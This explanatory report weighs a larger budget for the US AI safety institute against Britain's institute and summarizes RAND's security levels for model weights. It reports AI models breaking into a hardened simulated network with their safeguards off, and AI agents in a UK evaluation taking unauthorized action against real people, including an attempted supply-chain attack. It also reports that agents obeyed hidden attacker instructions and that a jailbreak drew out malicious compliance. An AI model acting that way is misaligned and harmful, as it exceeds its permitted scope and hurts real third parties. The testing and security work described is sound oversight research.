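The institute competes for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Kratsios told the hearing that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, on top of salary. The highest salary on the ordinary federal pay scale is about an eighth of that average award, and no plausible appropriation would close the gap.

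IFP wants the institute to use special pay authorities for senior researchers and team leaders. Only a few people would need them, so the added cost would be modest. Paying 20 senior staff $400,000 each instead of $195,200 would add about $4 million in salaries. The obstacle is legal permission more than money, which is why members of the House committee argued about the limit of 15 expert hires in Obernolte's bill as well as the $20 million. IFP also lists temporary assignments from universities and other agencies, which federal rules allow, as a stopgap.

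Some people will take a large pay cut for this work. The US institute's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. The British government has recruited more widely. Its institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, ran OpenAI's governance team. They presumably gave up a lot of income for early access to every company's models and some influence over what governments do about them. An institute that can't offer that access and influence will find it harder to hire at any salary it can afford, and political turmoil at the US institute in 2026 has probably made hiring harder still.

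NIST's AI program left money unspent in FY2025, possibly because it couldn't hire fast enough. A sudden increase to $84 million would make unspent money more likely. IFP's estimate is for a fully staffed institute, and hiring that staff would take several years.

### The British comparison

Supporters' best evidence that a government can do this work is the UK AI Security Institute, which was also founded in 2023. The British institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It also distributes more than £15 million in research grants.

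Transformer says that the British institute has almost six times the money of the US institute, while the Associated Press says that the US institute gets about one-eighth as much as the British one. The difference comes mainly from the figure used for the US budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times the $15 million that the US institute had with its modernization loan, and 8.9 times the $10 million that Congress appropriated. The Associated Press probably used a lower exchange rate or rounded, since one-ninth would be closer. Six is the better number for what the two institutes could spend in 2026. Eight or nine will be more accurate once the loan runs out, unless Congress approves the increase.

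The gap is likely to grow. In October the British government announced another £120 million for its institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which would add £40 million a year if spread over three years. Mint's *AI oversight* also mentions £240 million that the institute received in 2025. That is probably the £66 million annual budget counted over a longer period, since it would cover about three and a half years at that rate.

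IFP's $84 million estimate is very close to Britain's $89 million, but Britain's figure doesn't independently confirm it, because IFP used the British institute's staffing as one of its benchmarks.

The British institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In MLex's summary of the findings, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and testers could still override every model's safeguards. The British government says the institute is helping companies fix flaws before people use the models widely (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025)).

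The companies' own documents partly support the claim that the larger British institute gets more done before release. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models, which describe each model's abilities and safety tests. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American one. This is the most direct evidence for the claim, but the companies decide what to publish, and the US institute may have passed on findings in classified or confidential form. Its smaller record may also reflect limits on access or authority as much as a lack of money.

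### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the British institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy.

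Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The British institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defenses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model began on one computer connected to the network, with no password or account, and had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research section's main administrator. The designers had not deliberately left a way in.

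| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed theories about how the network's services worked, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

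The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions, and one important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations now rely on. A configuration error also let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of a break-in. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, said the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But a larger computing budget or a skilled human working with the model might have improved the results, and the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British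 cybersecurity test* reported.

The result gives supporters an example of what public money can buy. A government tester showed that models released within months of each other differed sharply in a dangerous ability. In response, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

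It also casts doubt on part of IFP's estimate. IFP assumes that evaluations "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the institute could hire engineers early and move them to other work later. The British institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. The runs cost so little that building the range must have accounted for nearly all of the expense. If tests become outdated that quickly, the $24.6 million workstream for developing them will be a permanent cost, and a budget that assumes otherwise will be too small after the first few years.

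Even a well-funded tester can have serious accidents. In 2026, AI agents in one of the British institute's routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. The British institute disclosed the incident and has since changed the security of its tests, according to AISI. For a much smaller American institute that wants to test the same models, the incident is a reason to pay for secure facilities before running more tests.

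### What the US institute has published

The US institute's public record is shorter but still useful. After its joint pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it did another on OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Its best-known work since then has been on Chinese models, starting with an evaluation of three from DeepSeek in September 2025.

That evaluation compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. The biggest differences were in security. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were working on. When the institute used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of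 plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The security findings are most useful to a business or agency deciding whether to build on a DeepSeek model, because customers' messages or documents could manipulate the model into acting against the organization. They are less useful for assessing deliberate misuse, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it. The performance results were soon out of date, since DeepSeek had released V4 Pro by the following April and the institute had to test it separately.

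Fist and colleagues drew on the V4 Pro evaluation to estimate that Chinese models are about eight months behind. The British institute measured only cybersecurity skills and found a smaller gap. V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The two estimates cover different abilities, so both could be right. But anyone who argues that the United States has time to delay its own models needs to know which is closer to the true gap, and the best way to find out would be to test the same abilities repeatedly over time.

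The two institutes also assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cybersecurity. The British institute published the joint assessment on its website in July 2026. According to Transformer, the Trump administration had stopped the US institute from publishing its own assessments a month earlier.

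## Objections to a larger budget

Some critics of a larger budget want a strong government tester but think the institute's main problem is its weak position. Officials can ignore its results, stop it from publishing them or remove its director, and more money would not change that. Other critics think companies and private auditors should do the testing, or fear that a government tester will end up deciding which models people may use.

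### Directors, reports and the White House

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director in April 2026, and the White House made him resign four days later. According to a Washington Post report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall*, the White House acted after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had already effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It is fair to worry that a director might go easy on a former employer, but the usual answer is to keep the director out of decisions about that company.

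His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not disclose why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, left around the same time. Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

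The institute also lost control of what it publishes. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Six days later the announcement had disappeared, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported, and neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on testing. Hindustan Times carried that story in June as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which is also the main source for what happened next.

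Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had instructed the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross, but her published comments did not explain the halt.

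The institute kept testing models and sharing results inside the government, and it still publishes guidelines and research. The halt may also have had exceptions, since NDTV lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in June, among those the institute has published. But in August members of Congress began asking about the missing reports, and in November the Associated Press still said the institute had stopped publishing its research.

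The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials, that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and an informal arrangement makes it hard for Congress to find out who altered any findings.

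### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The best evidence that authority matters more than money comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models. Although the order was about foreign access, the models seem to have gone off the market altogether. Nearly three weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions and said Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

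The institute is part of the department that issued the order, and it seems to have tested a model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, in which the tests had little influence. The officials who weighed in on the first response included Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several White House aides, but apparently not Fall.

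Fall did more once the restrictions were in place. He held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, and Politico, as cited by Financial Express, reported that he was behind the talks with the company's executives on restoring access. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to reach a deal. So the institute was peripheral to the decision to restrict the models but helped end the restrictions.

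In this case the institute had access to a model, people who could test it, and results in time for the decision. A larger budget would not have given Fall a place among the officials who made that decision. However, the account relies heavily on anonymous sources and the test results are unpublished, so officials may have read the results carefully and acted on other considerations.

The institute was also sidelined elsewhere that summer. According to Transformer, it played only a marginal role in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the institute. A national security memo on AI threats had also excluded the institute.

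Supporters of a larger budget can reply that influence doesn't require legal power. The British institute has no legal power over companies either, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. It presumably earned some of that standing by finding flaws that others had missed, which takes staff and therefore money. But the British government also chose to listen. An American administration could do the same at no cost, and a larger appropriation can't make it do so.

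The two problems also make each other worse. According to Transformer, the institute still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington in mid-2026, so a lack of talent can't explain why officials passed it over. Since then it has lost its director and its best-known researcher. The next director will have to recruit people who have watched this happen. Some will want more money to take the risk, and others will refuse at any salary.

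### The argument for secrecy

Officials have a serious reason to keep some results secret. The June order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified benchmark for the hacking ability of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the arrangement but acknowledges that it is meant to stop adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

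The administration has applied secrecy much more widely than that. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in early August the administration finished the voluntary framework under which it reviews models before release, and that it went over the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others without publishing it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

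The government's letter of 30 October, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), gives the fullest official explanation so far. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, including the seven-page framework. It wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". For some records it also cited confidential business information, because it had used companies' customer lists to draw up the list of "trusted partners" with early access to a model. For others it cited the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

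Security is a convincing reason to keep test questions, attack methods and details of unpatched flaws secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rules of the process or a short summary of results. The British institute's Zero Energy report gave detailed results without explaining how to repeat the attack, and the US institute's warnings about DeepSeek were useful to businesses only because they were public.

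Secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the government treats companies equally. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* points out that the participating companies know the framework's contents, while their smaller competitors and the public don't. The administration has punished one developer over a policy dispute, so unequal treatment is a practical concern for every company the government reviews.

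### Whether the government should do the testing

Few prominent critics say the government should do no testing at all, though David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, comes close. He has warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever runs it, could slow releases and hinder innovation, an objection that applies to compulsory private audits as much as to the institute. Supporters can reply that the institute's tests are voluntary, and that officials mostly acted without it when they imposed the June restrictions, which did keep models from users. But a more influential institute might have supported those restrictions, so Sacks's concern remains.

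Kratsios's view that the institute should focus on standards is a narrower objection. He said in January that standards are what NIST is "really good at", according to MeriTalk, but by July he also wanted more people to test models, so his view seems to have changed. Standards and testing are also hard to separate, because writing a good standard for evaluations requires having run many of them.

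Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants an independent, industry-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay market salaries and would not depend on Congress for money. However, FINRA is effectively a regulator. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Copying it for AI would take a law and a competent government supervisor, which would need some of the skills that a larger budget for the institute would pay for.

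The fear of a regulator that nobody voted for has become more concrete since August, though it is now mainly about the White House, not the institute. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same point from the center-left and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Both groups object to a process that has no published rules and that companies can't realistically refuse now that the Commerce Department has shown it can block a model. Neither opposes testing, and Protect Democracy explicitly wants rigorous tests.

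Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act addresses this fear. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the institute no power to make or enforce rules, and it forbids any federal, state or local government to use what a developer shares with the institute to regulate the developer's related activities. That should reassure companies, but the Commerce Department might be unable to act on a developer's own files even if they showed that a model was dangerous. It is unclear whether the ban would also cover the results of the institute's own tests.

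A government tester can also become too close to the companies it tests. The institute needs their permission to see unreleased models, recruits from their staff and has OpenAI as a defender in Washington. Obernolte's bill would require it to consult developers before publishing standards and get their consent before disclosing anything they had shared. With a larger appropriation, the institute would not have to depend on gifts or fees, but it would still need the companies' goodwill for access. Compulsory access would solve that problem, but critics who worry most about regulation would object because it would make the institute much more like a regulator.

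The President's FY2027 request would take money for a larger institute from other NIST research, as critics complain. This is an objection to how the administration would pay for the increase, and Congress could meet it by adding new money to NIST's total.

### The September accord

The administration's alternative is an agreement it reached with AI companies in late September 2026, after reports that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to set voluntary standards and work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing".

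The accord needs no appropriation, and private auditors can start sooner than a government office that must wait for a budget and security clearances. But the accord's audits focus narrowly on whether a model works as its designers intended, and a model that does can still help a user plan an attack. A government tester with access to classified knowledge is best placed to judge that danger. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance, and the published accounts describe no penalty for a company that fails an audit or ignores the result.

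Days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and to Wiles, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Kupor's interest in government checks suggests that the White House may still want the institute's skills, but the institute has no place in the force's leadership.

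### Remedies that money can't buy

Writing the institute into law is the remedy with the widest support. Obernolte's bill would increase the institute's influence more than one might expect from the $20 million. The director would have a right to take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June 2026, that would have given Fall a legal claim to take part, but no one would have had to listen to him. A decision that the president's closest advisers settle among themselves may also never go through a formal process.

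The bill would not have kept Burns in the job, because it would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the director with no fixed term and no limit on removal. It would not have kept the reports public either, because the director "may" publish assessments and so could be ordered not to. A fixed term and a duty to explain any early removal to Congress would protect the institute's independence much better, at almost no cost.

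Some members of Congress have discussed moving the institute, and the bill would let the Commerce Secretary study a transfer from NIST to another part of the department. According to Transformer, lawmakers have also considered the departments of Energy, War and State. Part of the reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. The Energy Department is the strongest candidate because it employs nuclear weapons experts and has agreements with AI companies over its supercomputers. But moving would take up a year or more of the staff's attention, and the White House can overrule an office in any department. Moving to the War Department would probably also make more of the work secret.

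Licensed private verifiers are the most ambitious remedy. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan first proposed them in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the institute's director would have licensed the verifiers and received reports of safety incidents, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It would apply its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), sets out the main steps:

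1. Each of these developers must retain a licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.
2. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
3. The Secretary may then restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on fresh findings.
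4. The developer can challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify it, and then in court.

The Secretary could also act without a referral. A 45-day order would have been long enough for the restrictions on Mythos and Fable, but the Commerce Department would have had to state its reasons and its conditions for lifting the order, and to send the order to Congress. The department might still have avoided these steps by relying on export controls and citing a danger other than an imminent catastrophe.

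Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill because it would license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods, instead of fixing one method in law. However, developers would choose their own verifiers and would be tempted to choose lenient ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to prevent this by requiring applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and report where their money comes from. A verifier loses its license if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That gives verifiers a strong reason to be thorough, provided that the government can tell when a model is inadequately protected, which requires testers of its own.

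The bill provides almost nothing for such testers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions the institute. It gives the work to a new Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. The Under Secretary's office exists only through one line in the definitions and has no authorized funding or special hiring power. The earlier draft had authorized $100 million a year for the institute and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Congress could therefore create broad authority with nobody to exercise it, which is the opposite of the mistake that critics of a larger budget warn about.

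The bill is unlikely to pass soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties but no action since the bill was referred to committee on 23 July, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations of the same kind on developers. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal override of state laws a "non-starter" when the earlier draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and most Democrats also thought that draft went too far.

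None of these bills would require the institute to publish its findings, though a publication requirement is the cheapest remedy and the one that most directly addresses the events of 2026. Congress could require an unclassified summary of each assessment by a set deadline, with the sensitive details in a classified annex. Companies might then refuse to volunteer their models, which is a good reason to start with foreign open-weight models.

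### Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of authority

The institute published its assessments of Chinese models on a budget of $10 million a year and stopped when officials told it to, so a lack of money did not keep the later reports from the public.

The next decision to restrict or delay an American model will help show whether the institute needs a larger budget. If the institute has tested the model and officials decide without its results, as seems to have happened in June, more money would not have helped. If officials ask for an assessment and it takes a month because the institute's few specialists are busy with another model, the institute is short of money.

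Evidence from hiring will take longer. If Congress funds the new posts the President requested and most are still empty a year later, the remedy will depend on why candidates declined. Complaints about salary would point to pay rules, which Congress can change, while complaints about politics would mean the institute has to become more independent before it can usefully grow.

The most useful figure would be the number of unreleased models that developers offered to the institute, compared with the number it tested thoroughly. Many offers that it could not take up would be strong evidence for a larger budget, but few offers would mean that companies see little reason to cooperate, which more staff would not change. Obernolte's bill already requires the annual report to Congress to cover the institute's budget, personnel gaps and performance measures, so the committee could add these two numbers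 in one sentence.

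## What stronger security at an AI company involves

To strengthen its security, a company first has to decide which attackers it needs to keep out. Multifactor login will stop many amateur hackers, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 should be able to stop attackers up to OC3. Much of the later work on AI security uses these terms.

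General security frameworks increasingly let each organization set its own requirements. RAND considered this reasonable when a break-in mainly hurts the organization itself, but a problem when it could harm society. Some AI companies had also promised to tighten security as their models became more dangerous, without saying how. With a shared scale, an outsider can ask a company which attackers it expects to stop and compare the answer with a list of measures.

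### Five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to a company's model weights and grouped them into nine categories. Four of these cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, abusing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around that system. The others are attacks specific to AI, interception of hard-to-reach data and networks, physical intrusion, tampering through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The researchers included most of the attacks because someone had already used them successfully, and a few because the experts thought them likely or several experts said they had happened in secret.

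The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation at each level was to carry out each attack against an average technology company. If an attack scored above 1 for OC4 but not for OC3, the defense against it belongs at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. The scores are a rough consensus, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. The true risk may be higher, because states hide their best methods and can reuse an expensive method at little extra cost.

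| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
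| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, with state resources | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

An insider usually has far less time, money and skill than a criminal group, but starts with access that the group would have to work to get. RAND grouped the two because defending against them costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The same state can operate at OC4 or OC5, depending on how much it wants the target. Leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

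AI has probably made the lower budgets misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the British institute's Zero Energy test was $168, well within an amateur's $1,000 budget. That test was easier than a real attack, so the result doesn't mean an amateur could steal a frontier developer's weights. But an attacker with little money can now do some work that used to require a skilled team, so a company that chose its security level from the 2024 scores should check those scores again.

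### What each security level adds

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Standard cloud hosting, multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, stronger encryption, physical login keys, outside security tests, a response team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | A few central copies of the weights, restricted ways of using them, two-person approval for sensitive code, background checks, a program against insider threats |
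| SL4 | Physically separate storage, a hardware limit on outgoing data, encryption while the model is running, a security team that can veto product decisions |
| SL5 | A network with no outside connection, armed guards, specially vetted hardware and software, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice for any technology company. Cost and effort rise steeply after SL2. From SL4 up, a company cannot trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points, so it has to build the most important protections into specialized equipment.

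RAND concluded in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5 and that anyone who tried would probably need help from national security agencies. By RAND's definitions, a system at any lower level "can likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to withstand, but a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attackers it is meant to withstand.

Strong protection in one area can't make up for a weakness in another. A company with excellent network security is still exposed if an employee can walk out with a copy of the weights. Companies also need independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. The number of layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a capable state may know about many flaws that nobody else has found.

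The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and had a more basic disagreement about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore presents the lists as a starting point for a company's security team, and a company that completes one can't be sure it is safe from the attackers that list is meant to stop.

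### Fewer copies and narrower access

Every extra copy of the weights gives an attacker another chance to steal them, and researchers may make copies on other servers for their own experiments. At SL2 a company either blocks stray copies or searches its network for them. At SL3 it keeps the weights in a small number of central locations, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Security staff may also leave a fake copy on a poorly protected server that sets off an alarm when opened. Many experts doubt that such traps work.

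An employee who can read the weight file can also copy it, so at SL3 even authorized staff use the weights only through restricted software. Customers of commercial models already work this way, sending in text and getting text back. Researchers who adjust a model need more access, but they can send in training signals and receive results without seeing the weights. Researchers who want to run their own code can do so on a protected machine that lets very little data out. Those who need complete freedom can work in a sealed room, on a computer with no outside connections.

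The restricted software is difficult to design because a user who can call a function without limit could eventually collect the whole file, even if each call reveals only a single number. Security staff therefore have to review how people could combine and repeat the functions, as well as what each one does.

RAND suggests limits of 100 people with access to the protected machines, 50 with access to the sealed room and 20 who can make copies. Some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software would make strict limits easier to work under, because fewer researchers would need direct access. However, popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, need full access to the weights. A company at SL3 would have to replace these tools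 or confine them to the sealed room.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weight files are very large, so a company can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the place where it stores them. Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and only 1 gigabyte a day can leave. A thief who used the entire allowance would need about five and a half years to get the whole file out. By then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

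At SL4, the limit on data transfer speed has to be physical, for example a cable that can't carry data any faster. An intruder who has taken over every computer inside still can't get around it, even if nobody notices the intrusion.

The 2,000-day estimate is too optimistic, because a thief can store each weight less precisely and still have a model that works well, and part of a model may be useful alone. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take 200 days to steal. For SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size. That is about 270 megabytes a day for this model, and at that rate a thief would need two years to take the useful 200 gigabytes.

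The suggested figures don't always fit together. For the protected machines at SL3, one example limits total output per year to less than 1 percent of the weights' size, or 20 gigabytes for this model. Another gives up to 50 accounts 1 gigabyte each per month, or 600 gigabytes a year. One dishonest researcher with that quota would need more than 160 years to take the weights, but 50 working together, or one intruder controlling all 50 accounts, would need 40 months. A company would have to set its quotas according to the size of its own models.

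The limit is much harder to apply to public products. If 100 million customers each received 2 kilobytes of text a day, the model would send out 200 gigabytes daily, 200 times the allowance in the example. The company could divide its customers among 200 separately limited sites, but each site would need its own copy of the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

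### Protecting the weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing narrows this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip, which the rest of the computer can't read. For this to work, the decryption key must never leave the protected area, and the area must run only code that the company has checked. That code should return only the model's answer.

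The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The versions available for AI chips also did not protect against physical tampering.

RAND's SL5 proposal goes further and would keep the weights permanently inside sealed, tamper-resistant devices. The organizations that secure internet connections already protect their most important encryption keys in a similar way. Nobody had built such a device for AI models, and it was unclear how developers could copy weights between devices fast enough to serve customers.

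### Staff, suppliers and buildings

At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, so one dishonest employee can't weaken the system alone. An attacker could still take over two employees' computers and approve a change overnight, so at SL4 a change to the software that handles the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, which gives other staff time to notice and block it. At SL5, nobody works with the system alone.

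Staff vetting is meant to find people who might steal data, but many who help a foreign government do so unknowingly. A recruiter can pose as an activist or a potential business partner and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. RAND recommends background checks for everyone at SL3, and further screening every six months for people who can reach the weights. It also recommends training staff to report warning signs, citing a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

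At SL4, a company would also vet its investors, because an investor can press the company to share access with a partner. At SL5, executives and staff who handle sensitive material would have personal protection, because criminals or foreign agents could threaten them or their families.

Companies also depend on equipment and software made by others. At SL3, a company checks that any supplier with access to sensitive material is as secure as the company is. At SL4, it allows only approved programs to run on sensitive machines and examines the code inside its hardware. RAND singled out AI chips and network cards as a particularly large gap. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it relies on so many other packages, so companies would have to put great effort into securing it or write their own.

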